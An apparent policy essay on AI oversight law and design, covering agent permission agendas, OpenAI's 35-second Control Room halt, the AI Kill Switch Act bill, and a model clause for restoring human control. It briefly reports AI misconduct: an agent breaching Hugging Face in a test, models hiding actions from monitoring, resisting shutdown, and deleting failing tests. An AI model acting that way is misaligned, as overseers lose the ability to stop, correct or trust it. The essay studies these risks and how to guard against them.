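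They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts. Another objection is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem. They accept that these help, but point out that a person has to be alert to use them. The harder obstacle may be commercial, because most of the remedies would slow people down, while business customers who use the automatic check submit about 25% more code changes, according to Anthropic.

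### Limits set before an agent acts

If nobody can usefully review every action, people can decide beforehand what the agent may do. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea with the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies and declines invitations, and handles dozens of items an hour. If the research leader approved every reply, she might as well write them herself. But if she only looked at monthly patterns, she would find out too late that the agent had offended a collaborator.

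Under their proposal, she first writes an agenda containing rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must come back to her. While the agent works within this agenda, she intervenes only when one of those conditions is met, for example when a journalist sends a message or someone requests unpublished data. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and why, and revises the agenda.

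A manager delegates to a human assistant in much the same way. Baum and colleagues think the crucial difference is that the assistant picks up an organisation's unwritten expectations from coworkers and can explain their understanding of those expectations in conversation. An AI agent has no comparable background, so the researcher has to write down things she would never need to tell a person.

This is where the approach is most likely to fail. If the agenda forbids sending unpublished results to journalists, the agent could comply in each of four short replies to the same reporter and still reveal the finding across all four. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner's related finding that a permission granted in advance may not fit a later situation. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures in writing the agenda,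 in translating it into a form the agent can follow, in the agent's compliance and in the later inspection. In each case, a different person should have acted.

They also hold that the researcher must answer for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. That is reasonable for someone who chose to delegate and could have set narrower limits. It is harsher on an employee whose company supplied the agent and wrote the rules, and it could make that employee the kind of moral crumple zone Elish describes.

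Limits work best when they do not depend on how the agent interprets them. An agent that has the password to the payroll system might misread an instruction to leave salaries alone, but withholding the password prevents it from changing them through that system. The ICRC's proposal for weapons and the Machinery Regulation's limits on movement rely on the same principle, but listing the harmful things an agent can do with an email account is harder than measuring the space around a robot arm.

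European law may not require any of this for an ordinary agent. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that most agents count as AI systems under the AI Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. They also find the Act's approach to oversight badly suited to systems designed to work largely without people. Their opening example is an agent that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal and lost more than $1,000 through a string of poor decisions, including giving away a games console. An overseer could not have seen from any single output that the business was failing.

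### Halting a model within 35 seconds

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, have their own ways of stopping them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards for research, internal use and release to customers. OpenAI's models have no internet connection during training, and the training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

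OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's central stopping system, which tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the steps. Monitoring software, or a person acting on its alert, marks a job for termination. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly before checking them again. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again.

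Refusing by default is a sound choice for research, because an interrupted experiment rarely endangers anyone. The same rule could cause serious trouble for customers who depend on a model, and OpenAI has separate arrangements for the services it sells.

The 35 seconds start after the decision to stop the job, and reaching that decision can take much longer. Knight Capital's router ran for 45 minutes mainly because staff could not work out what was wrong. If OpenAI's monitoring took ten minutes to detect a problem and a person took two more to decide, the total delay would be 12 minutes and 35 seconds, and Control Room would account for less than 5% of it. Blocking a model's output also does not necessarily stop a program the model has already started or retrieve a file it has already sent.

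Detection may also be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as acknowledging that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that ranks human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown, and must fail at its task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

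Microsoft's code therefore sets out what the company wants from its models, but only tests of trained models could show whether they behave that way. OpenAI's promise is easier to check because its system does not need the model's cooperation. An outsider could trigger a halt and time it. But the figure comes from OpenAI, and it describes research jobs on the company's own computers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation an "aspirational north star". No law obliges either company to keep a halt system, so both can also change their policies whenever they like.

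### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

A bill in the US Congress would create such an obligation. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that in late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. His election as chair of the House Democratic caucus should help him promote it. However, other members back a broader rival, the FRONTIER Act, and Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing and audits.

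The U.S. House of Representatives' proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company would be covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar route, and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

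Both thresholds could have odd effects. If cloud prices halved, a model whose computing had been worth $150 million would drop below the limit without becoming less capable. If a company must count revenue separately for each model, a new one could be on sale for up to a year before the law applied, and its successor might have replaced it by then. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update the definitions every year and could correct both problems.

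Within 90 days of the bill's passage, DHS would have to issue rules requiring these companies to keep the technical ability to

- stop a system from producing output,
- end users' access to it,
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and
- shut the system down.

DHS would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. These options are more flexible than a single off switch, but DHS could decide not to require them. The bill sets no time limit for a shutdown and does not require companies to practise one, whereas European trading firms must test their kill function every year. DHS would also publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, due three months after the compulsory rules.

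### Orders, appeals and penalties

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these powers after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom would have a veto.

There are four kinds of covered incident. The first is interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down. The second is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. The third is a system hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from monitoring. The fourth is loss of control, meaning the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. None of these counts if it happens during structured testing.

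| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Company reports an incident to DHS | 15 days after learning of it |
| Company preserves the model and its records, notifies users and confirms compliance | As soon as practicable after an order |
| Company asks DHS to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| DHS decides | 5 days after the request; no answer counts as a refusal |
| Company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |

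An order stays in force while DHS reconsiders it, and the bill sets no expiry date. The company must preserve the model, so it could later switch the system back on.

After a hearing, DHS could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it broke the general rules and up to $20 million for each day it broke the rules on emergency orders. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so each day of defying an emergency order could cost it about two weeks' revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the $20 million maximum would be about 15% of daily revenue, which might not be enough to make it comply.

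The bill's reporting timetable suits slow problems better than fast ones. A company could wait two weeks before reporting that its system had hidden its actions from monitoring, and DHS might not know until then. In the meantime, the company would decide whether to stop the system, because the bill requires it to have a kill switch but doesn't require it to use the switch unless ordered to.

### The case for the bill

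*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who argues that no law guarantees developers can shut down their most powerful systems. The companies' existing safeguards are voluntary, so they do not fully address this concern. The press release also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a shutdown requirement, though it is harder to agree on who should order a shutdown.

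A second argument is that the government already shuts models down using laws meant for other purposes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after researchers found a way to bypass one model's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later that month. A dedicated law would at least require a report to Congress and an audit, and provide a route to court.

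However, the bill might not have covered either event its sponsors cite. The June case does not clearly match a covered incident, because a weakness in a model's safeguards is not yet a harm, a deception or a loss of control. The July breach may have fallen outside the bill because it began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that what happened on another company's systems was not in a controlled environment. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain the poor fit.

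### Scope, government power and open models

The bill's most serious gap in scope is that it doesn't cover models a company uses only internally. It applies to systems that companies offer to others, so a developer could run its strongest model on its own research for months without any legal duty to be able to stop it. The cost of compliance is a weaker objection, because a company with $500 million in revenue from one system, the bill's threshold, should be able to afford a way to turn it off. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, expects opposition because building these controls is "costly and burdensome", but also notes that few companies would reach the threshold.

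The risk that a government will misuse the power deserves more weight. Read literally, the term "loss of control" could cover an agent deleting failing tests when its user wanted working code, since that was not the intended goal. An order must be proportionate, but the Secretary first decides whether it is, and the company has to obey while it appeals. All three officials involved belong to the same administration. The government had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military use of its models, so a company might reasonably fear that a shutdown order would be used to pressure it. The bill also exempts companies' non-public information from freedom of information laws, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an order was justified.

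This danger would remain even if the emergency power were removed, because June's export controls would still be available. A narrower definition of loss of control, an expiry date and a faster hearing before a judge would reduce the danger without weakening the duty to keep a working switch.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy. The developer could close its own hosted service but could not stop those copies. A company that publishes weights without hosting the model may fall outside the bill. If it does host the model, the requirement to be able to shut down "such technology" could mean either its own service or every copy in the world. The second reading would in effect forbid large companies from releasing weights. DHS would have to consider how companies make weights available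 when it updates the definitions, so Congress would be leaving this choice to the department.

### Customers of a system that is switched off

A shutdown order would also affect people who had done nothing wrong. Suppose a hospital group uses a frontier model to sort patients' messages by urgency, and DHS orders the developer to shut it down on a Friday night. The bill requires the developer to tell its users "to the extent practicable", but it does not require advance warning. By Saturday morning, staff would have to read thousands of messages themselves or risk missing an urgent one.

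DHS would have to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when it wrote the rules. Switching to an earlier version of the model could keep the hospital's service running, unless that version had the same fault. The bill does not require customers to have their own fallback. Montana's original bill would have required infrastructure operators to have one, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

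Bhargava says that companies are asking AI suppliers for a contractual power to stop a system that misbehaves, because they cannot unplug software that runs on someone else's computers. Such a clause lets the hospital stop the system, but whoever stops it, the hospital still needs enough staff to read the messages.

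## How a duty to restore human control could be drafted

Legal rules in different fields each address part of the problem of taking back control from a machine. The table compares these rules, Montana's bill as introduced, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

| Case | Time available | Who can intervene | State restored | Staffing | Testing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence (Patriot, US directive) | About a minute | Crew | Fire withheld | No number | Review before fielding | No fine |
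| High-risk AI (EU AI Act) | No limit set | Assigned overseer | Halt in an undefined "safe state" | No number, except for biometric matches | Provider tests the system | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Infrastructure (Montana bill) | "Reasonable" | Deployer | Human control | No number | Yearly, for the policy | None in that section |
| Decisions about drivers (GDPR) | A month to reply | Reviewer with authority | Decision reopened | No number | None in Article 22 | Fines, such as Uber's €825 million |
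| Level 3 car (UN Regulation 157) | Usually at least 10 seconds | Driver | Manual driving or a stop | One driver | Before approval | No approval |
| Robotaxi (California) | 30 seconds to answer officials | Remote staff, police, firefighters | Car moved or immobilised | No ratio | Quarterly reports on stuck cars | Smaller fleet or suspension |
| Factory robot (EU Machinery Regulation) | Often under a second | Worker or supervisor | Machine stopped, load held | No ratio | Outside assessment of AI safety functions | Set by each country |
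| Algorithmic trading (EU) | Immediate cancellation | Trading, risk or compliance staff | Orders cancelled, positions kept | "Sufficient number" | Yearly | Fines |
| Frontier model (Kill Switch bill) | No limit set | Company, or Homeland Security by order | Model off | No number | No drill | Up to $20 million a day |

The times range from under a second to a month, so a general law cannot use a single figure. Every rule gives someone the power to stop a system or change its decision, but hardly any specify how many people must be available to do it.

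These rules differ most in what remains to be done after a stop. A factory robot stops and keeps hold of its load, but a trading firm that cancels its orders still owns the shares it has already bought. Heavy penalties also do not always come with strict testing. For example, the Kill Switch bill has the largest daily fines but does not require a drill.

### When people may take control, and who decides

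The European Parliament's 2020 draft would have let people regain control "when needed", but did not specify who decides when that is. A better trigger is an overseer's reasonable suspicion that the system is causing serious harm or is about to. The overseer should not have to identify the cause first, because the harm can continue during the search. Knight Capital's router kept trading for 45 minutes while staff looked for the cause.

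Some faults develop too fast for anyone to suspect them in time, so the system should also stop when it breaches a preset limit or loses contact with its overseer. Warehouse robots, for example, should stop if their supervisor's screen goes blank. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification known as TS 8200, supports the rule on lost contact because it treats every uncertain state as unsafe.

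The overseer on shift must be able to act without asking a manager. The EDPS reports that some local managers in Poland's job centres discouraged staff from changing the computer's profiles or forbade them to do so, although staff formally had that power. In Australia, staff were supposed to check the debt notices from Robodebt, an automated system for recovering welfare overpayments. Their managers put the number of notices ahead of accuracy, and many staff processed notices without a proper review. The duty should therefore protect anyone who intervenes in good faith, even if the system turns out to have been right.

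A broad power to stop a system could be misused, for example by an employee with a grudge who halts a warehouse. One safeguard is to let one person stop the system but require two to restart it. People outside the organisation need a way to reach someone who can intervene, but they don't need the power to stop the whole system. For example, a firefighter needs to reach someone who can move a robotaxi, and a dismissed driver needs to reach someone who can reopen the case.

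### How fast, and into what state

The time limit should come from a comparison that the provider makes for each serious harm:

detection time + decision time + time to reach a safe state < time until the harm.

OpenAI's 35-second halt covers only the last step before the safe state. The calculation also has to use the time slow overseers need, not the average, because some people in the experiments on drivers took many times longer than average to take over. If the slowest overseers cannot act before the harm occurs, the system has to reach a safe state by itself.

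TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that "does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". Under this definition, a robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane is not in a safe state if it blocks a fire engine, even if it poses no danger to its passengers.

The specification also distinguishes safety from success. In its example, an AI system wrongly predicts that a customer will not repay a loan and blocks the application. The system has failed at its task, but ISO/IEC do not treat this as an unsafe state. The customer might disagree, so a legal definition has to specify whose unwanted consequences count.

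TS 8200 is most useful on the handover of control. It calls the places where someone can act on a system, such as a switch or a command, its control points. To transfer control, the person taking over must engage a set of control points, and whoever had control before must disengage from them. The Ethiopian 737 MAX crew disconnected the automation, but the switches they used also cut off the electric controls they needed to fly the aircraft. The law could therefore require a system to keep doing its task, or hold a safe state, until a person confirms that they have control. UN Regulation 157 comes close to this by requiring the car to keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over.

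According to the specification, people can control a system only if it shows them its state well enough and carries out their instructions. Knight's monitoring tool did not show the system's state well enough, and a robotaxi that remote staff cannot move does not carry out their instructions.

TS 8200 has limits as a basis for a duty to restore human control. Its "controller" can be another machine, so a system could meet the specification with no person involved. It also accepts that designers cannot list every possible state of a deep-learning system in advance. It describes controllability as a technical prerequisite for human oversight, so the law would still have to cover the people involved.

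### Staff, skill and drills

A deployer can estimate the minimum staff it needs from its busiest foreseeable hour:

requests per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60.

The company then has to add a margin of extra staff, because requests arrive unevenly. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo had enough staff for an ordinary evening but not for a surge. If a company cannot afford to staff for its peak, it can run fewer machines.

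A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much staff it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 1,000 tasks a day and six minutes per review, the first would take about 39 hours of review a day and the second about 30.

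Overseers also have to be alert. British air cargo screeners normally spend no more than 20 minutes at a time on a continuous flow of X-ray images, then take at least ten minutes away from them. A law could set similar limits for other monotonous oversight, and an inspector could check the rota for compliance.

They must also still be able to do the task without the AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts, may get worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. Nobody knows how quickly people lose such skills, and the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies reached different conclusions about whether they lose them at all. Requiring deployers to measure unaided performance therefore makes more sense than prescribing a fixed number of practice hours.

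Drills should cover failures as well as normal use. Htin argues that a hospital should be liable if it gives staff no simulation training for a diagnostic AI's errors, and cites US railway rules that require training in the limits of automated train control. A drill should also last long enough for a backlog to form. Switching off a hospital's tool without warning could harm patients, so the hospital could run the drill on a simulated list of cases or bring in extra staff for the day.

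### Records and the division of duties

Records should show what the overseer saw, when they acted and why. Uber lost its 2023 case partly because it could not show how its reviewers had influenced the decisions. Records may also show whether a person did the work at all. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, relays a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

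The provider knows most about how the system fails, while the deployer decides how many people are on shift. Htin would require deployers to design the work around what people can do, developers to show that their systems are robust, and both to monitor and report failures.

This division leaves a gap if each side relies on the other. A provider might test its tool with radiologists who read six scans an hour, and a hospital might then expect its radiologists to read twelve. The provider should therefore publish the conditions under which overseers succeeded in its test. A hospital that departs from those conditions should have to run its own test.

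### A model clause

The following clause combines these elements. The figures in square brackets are choices for the legislature.

1. The deployer of a high-risk AI system shall be able to stop the system, override its outputs and return its task to people.
2. An overseer may use these powers on reasonable suspicion of serious harm, without permission and without knowing the cause. No employer may penalise an overseer for doing so in good faith.
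3. The provider shall estimate how quickly each foreseeable serious harm can develop. It may rely on overseers to prevent that harm only if at least [95%] of those tested bring the system to a safe state in time. Otherwise the system shall reach a safe state automatically.
4. The provider shall define and test a safe state for each way of using the system. The deployer shall show that the interrupted work can wait or that people can do it.
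5. The deployer shall have enough competent staff for the highest demand it can reasonably foresee, or limit its use of the system.
6. The deployer shall hold a realistic drill at least [once a year] and after any major change to the system or its staffing.
7. The provider shall build in the necessary records. The deployer shall keep them for [two years] and report the results of its drills to the regulator.
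8. The regulator may fine a provider or deployer that breaches this duty, and may restrict the system's use until a new test succeeds.
9. An overseer's presence or signature does not in itself relieve the provider or deployer of liability. An overseer is not liable for harm that they lacked the information, time or power to prevent.

Paragraph 1 allows a deployer to limit who may override individual outputs, as long as someone can. Such a limit is useful when overseers would otherwise overturn too many correct results.

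### The clause in a hospital

The hospital's brain-scan tool analyses patients' scans and also decides the order in which the radiologist sees them. Suppose an untreated bleed can cause serious harm within an hour. If the tool misses a bleed and puts the scan at the bottom of the list, the radiologist cannot correct the mistake until she opens the scan. If she takes 90 minutes to reach it, nobody can meet the time limit in paragraph 3, however skilled she is.

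The hospital could solve this with a rule in the software that no scan waits longer than 40 minutes, whatever its score. That leaves 20 minutes to read the scan and call a surgeon.

The safe state is a list without the tool's ranking, in which emergency doctors mark the most urgent cases. It is safe only if enough people can read the scans. Suppose 20 scans arrive in the busiest hour and each takes eight minutes to read unaided, for a total of 160 minutes of work. The hospital then needs at least three radiologists. Two could read only 15 scans an hour, so if scans kept arriving at that rate, 15 patients would be waiting after three hours. If the night shift has two radiologists, the hospital needs a third on call, an agreement with another hospital, or a way to send some patients elsewhere.

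In the drill, staff would work through a simulated busy evening without the tool. The hospital would record the longest wait and how many bleeds the radiologists missed, and compare both with its results when the tool is on.

### The clause in a warehouse

In a warehouse with 200 mobile robots, a robot could hit a worker within a second, so paragraph 3 rules out a supervisor as the safeguard. The robot has to detect the worker and stop by itself.

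The supervisor can deal with slower problems. For example, if a faulty map sends robots into a staff walkway, the supervisor should be able to halt the whole fleet with one command. In the safe state, each robot has stopped away from fire exits and secured its load. A robot that loses its network connection should also enter this state.

If four employees need three minutes to check and restart each robot, the whole fleet will take 150 minutes to return to work. This delay is expensive for the company but not usually dangerous, because most parcels can wait. Lawmakers have no reason to require enough staff to pick every order by hand, but the company does need enough people to free an injured worker or move a robot from an exit at once. A warehouse that supplies urgent medicines to hospitals would also need a manual way to find and send them.

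### Measuring compliance with false threats

Airports already test overseers while they work. Real weapons rarely appear in baggage, so many airports use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of weapons or bombs into images of passengers' bags. The screener then learns whether they spotted the false threat. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to get extra training and pass a test before they resume screening.

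Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied the method at a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the false threats. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and the screeners found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These faults affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray, but only 8% of images of bags.

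Unrealistic images can make scores misleading, because screeners may learn to spot the flaws rather than the weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the method serves its purpose, since screeners considered two-thirds of the images realistic. The false threats also make targets more common and give screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. The test can therefore improve the performance it measures, so its scores may not apply to workplaces that do not use it.

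A hospital could do the same with old scans and real errors its tool has made. It would have to keep the test scans out of patients' records and remove them before anyone acted on them. It would also need a fairly large sample. If radiologists caught 44 of 50 planted errors, or 88%, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%. If they caught 88% of 500 errors, the range would narrow to about 85% to 91%.

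The catch rate alone is not enough, because a screener who flagged every bag would score 100%. The table lists measures for the main parts of the duty and the weaker evidence a deployer might offer instead.

| Part of the duty | What to measure | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting errors | Planted errors caught, and correct results overturned | Override rate |
| Acting in time | Time from the start of a fault to the safe state, including slow overseers | Time from pressing the button |
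| Staffing | Longest wait at peak demand | Average staff numbers |
| Manual skill | Performance without the system | Completed training |
| Authority | Interventions that managers blocked or punished | A written policy |

Measuring all this for every system would be expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests using a checklist and adding an experiment when the checklist results are unclear. It also warns that organisations can claim afterwards that almost any arrangement was the best possible. Regulators could reduce that risk by agreeing the pass mark before the test.

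### Proof before use, and distrust of overseers

Ben Green would require proof that oversight works before an agency can rely on it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policy documents and found none that required agencies to test beforehand how people and the algorithm work together.

Under Green's proposal, an agency first has to justify using the algorithm. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how far the algorithm can be trusted and how much the decision depends on individual judgement. A reliable algorithm could make routine decisions largely by itself, while an unreliable one should have no part in decisions that need a lot of individual judgement.

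If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would run experiments, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would do the job. It could adopt the system only if the experiments suggested that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The agency would then publish its case and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

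This puts responsibility on the people who choose the system. Green describes a Black man's wrongful arrest in Detroit after a mistaken facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigators, although he had said that the technology was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the investigators should have been more careful, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible for the use of such a system.

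The proposal covers government, but the model clause applies its central idea to companies by requiring them to run tests before they rely on overseers. The clause leaves out the public vote because a vote is better suited to a police force than to a warehouse. Deciding what counts as success is harder. The legal scholar Johann Laux broadly supports Green's demand for evidence, but points out that a measure of deaths and injuries is easier to agree on than a measure of fairness.

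Laux observes that overseers can be incompetent or have bad incentives. He proposes "institutionalised distrust", which would subject overseers to checks like those democracies place on officials. Overseers would have to justify their role with evidence of competence, and people could appeal against their decisions. Some decisions would need several people, auditors would rotate, no oversight body would have unlimited power, and the public could see how well oversight performs.

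These checks can conflict. A rotating auditor is less likely to grow close to a company but has less time to learn how its systems work. Group decisions are not necessarily better. Laux notes that the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches may guard against a corrupt or careless reviewer, but that two people are usually too few to gain much from combining their judgements.

His argument suggests that the model clause should bar managers whose bonuses depend on a system's output from running its drills. An outside body could choose the planted errors and publish the results. However, overseers who expect punishment for every missed error may start rejecting correct results to protect themselves.

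### When the person who signs lacks control

Liability rules can reward companies for adding a person who does very little. Wilson and colleagues describe how the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. A company could therefore have gained by claiming to have a human in the loop.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the opposite view of such approvals. In its example, a reviewer handles 300 of an AI agent's proposals a day. It treats the reviewer's approvals as evidence that the oversight was badly designed, and argues that the organisation remains accountable under data protection law. No court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the person who reviews its actions.

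Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta examines how Spanish and French courts could approach the question, as Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) reports. On her account, a person really controls a decision if they have the relevant information, understand how the system works, can contradict it and have the power to intervene. Records help prove that these conditions were met but do not give anyone control.

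Silva Urdaneta adds two limits. Poor oversight does not create liability unless it contributed to the harm, and an overseer's lack of power does not automatically make the provider or deployer liable. A court must still determine who controlled the relevant conditions. For instance, if a hospital ignored the provider's limit on scans per hour, the hospital is more likely to be liable.

Causation is hard to prove because even a good overseer misses some errors. Silva Urdaneta suggests that the doctrine of loss of chance may help, since it compensates people for losing an opportunity to avoid harm. If proper oversight would have caught 60% of a certain type of error, and the patient's injury is valued at €100,000, a court might award €60,000. Planted-error tests could supply the percentage, but hospitals have reason to fear tests that could help patients win compensation.

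Htin would go further and presume a developer negligent when its AI causes unexplained harm, unless the developer had followed a recognised standard. This would help victims, who rarely have access to the records. But a developer with good paperwork could escape liability. A narrower rule would presume fault when a provider or deployer cannot produce the records and test results that paragraph 7 requires.

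Blaming overseers for outcomes they could not change may not make them more careful. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

### Whether people make the results worse

The best evidence against a general duty is that human intervention often lowers accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis supports this, especially for tasks the AI does better than the person. This is a good argument against letting every employee override every result, but a weaker one against a power to stop the system, because a system that is usually better than people can still fail badly after an update or in a blackout. The model clause therefore relies on tests to decide where overrides help. If radiologists catch few errors and overturn many correct results, the hospital should restrict overrides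 of individual results and focus on detecting when the tool as a whole has gone wrong.

### Whether testing and automatic safeguards work better

In *The red flag for AI?* (2026), cybersecurity specialist Matt Palmer argues that testing before use, live monitoring and automatic circuit breakers control repeated errors better than human review of every AI decision. He compares such review to Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of each motor vehicle. He would keep human review for a small class of decisions that seriously affect someone.

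The evidence supports him on routine approvals. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic check caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. The EDPS also warns that organisations may neglect testing because they expect people to catch any problems.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the sequences of actions a flexible AI agent might take, and that thorough testing of such agents costs too much for most organisations that use them. After an automatic circuit breaker stops a system, someone still has to decide whether to restart it and what to do with the work that has piled up. A sensible law would require automatic safeguards for fast or repetitive errors and reserve human attention for unusual cases.

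### Small deployers

Many of these costs are the same for a small organisation as for a large one. If a detection experiment costs €50,000, it adds €5 per scan at a clinic that reads 10,000 scans a year, but only 10 cents at a hospital group that reads 500,000. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* adds that vague standards may deter small firms from using AI at all, because they have no compliance department to interpret the standards.

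The provider could run the experiment once for all its customers. If 100 clinics shared the cost, each would pay €500. A clinic would then need its own experiment only if it worked outside the tested conditions. Exempting small deployers instead would be wrong, since a missed bleed is just as dangerous in a small clinic.

Staffing is harder to share. A clinic with one radiologist cannot double its staff for a rare surge, but several clinics could pay for a common on-call service. They would have to make sure the service could cover all of them if the same faulty update affected them on the same night. If that costs too much, a clinic can use the tool only for patients who can wait.

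### Systems that people cannot take back

Some systems act too fast for anyone to intervene, and others are too complex for anyone to take over. A legislature can require such systems to enter a safe state automatically, limit them to a narrower use, or ban them.

| Option | When it works | What it costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic safe state | The system can reach it without human help | Some unnecessary stops | A car that stops when its driver does not respond |
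| Narrower use | Limits on place, time or task keep the possible harm small or slow | Part of the benefit | A fleet of robotaxis kept off freeways |
| Ban | Neither of the others makes the harm acceptable | The whole benefit | The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people |

It makes sense to consider an automatic safe state first, because it usually preserves most of the benefit. It depends on either the system or a separate device detecting the system's failure. Uber's test car in Tempe had neither protection, because its software misjudged the danger and the company had turned off the Volvo's own emergency brake.

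Narrower use does not require the system to recognise its own mistakes. A hospital could restrict its tool to adding warnings, so that it could not move any patient down the list. The tool could still cause false alarms, but it could not delay anyone by ranking them too low. The hospital would lose some of the time the tool saves.

A ban is the right choice when errors are grave and irreversible and no limit keeps them rare. It may also be right when inaccuracy is not the main objection. Green's example is police facial recognition, which many critics consider unjust even if it works well. Bans also have a drawback, because the people who did the task before made mistakes too. If an automatic brake prevents many more deaths than it causes, banning it because drivers cannot override it in time would make the roads more dangerous.

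AI models with published weights fit none of the three options well, because the developer no longer controls the copies. For these models, a legislature would have to apply the duty before publication, by requiring the developer to show that the harm would be tolerable even if nobody could ever switch the copies off.
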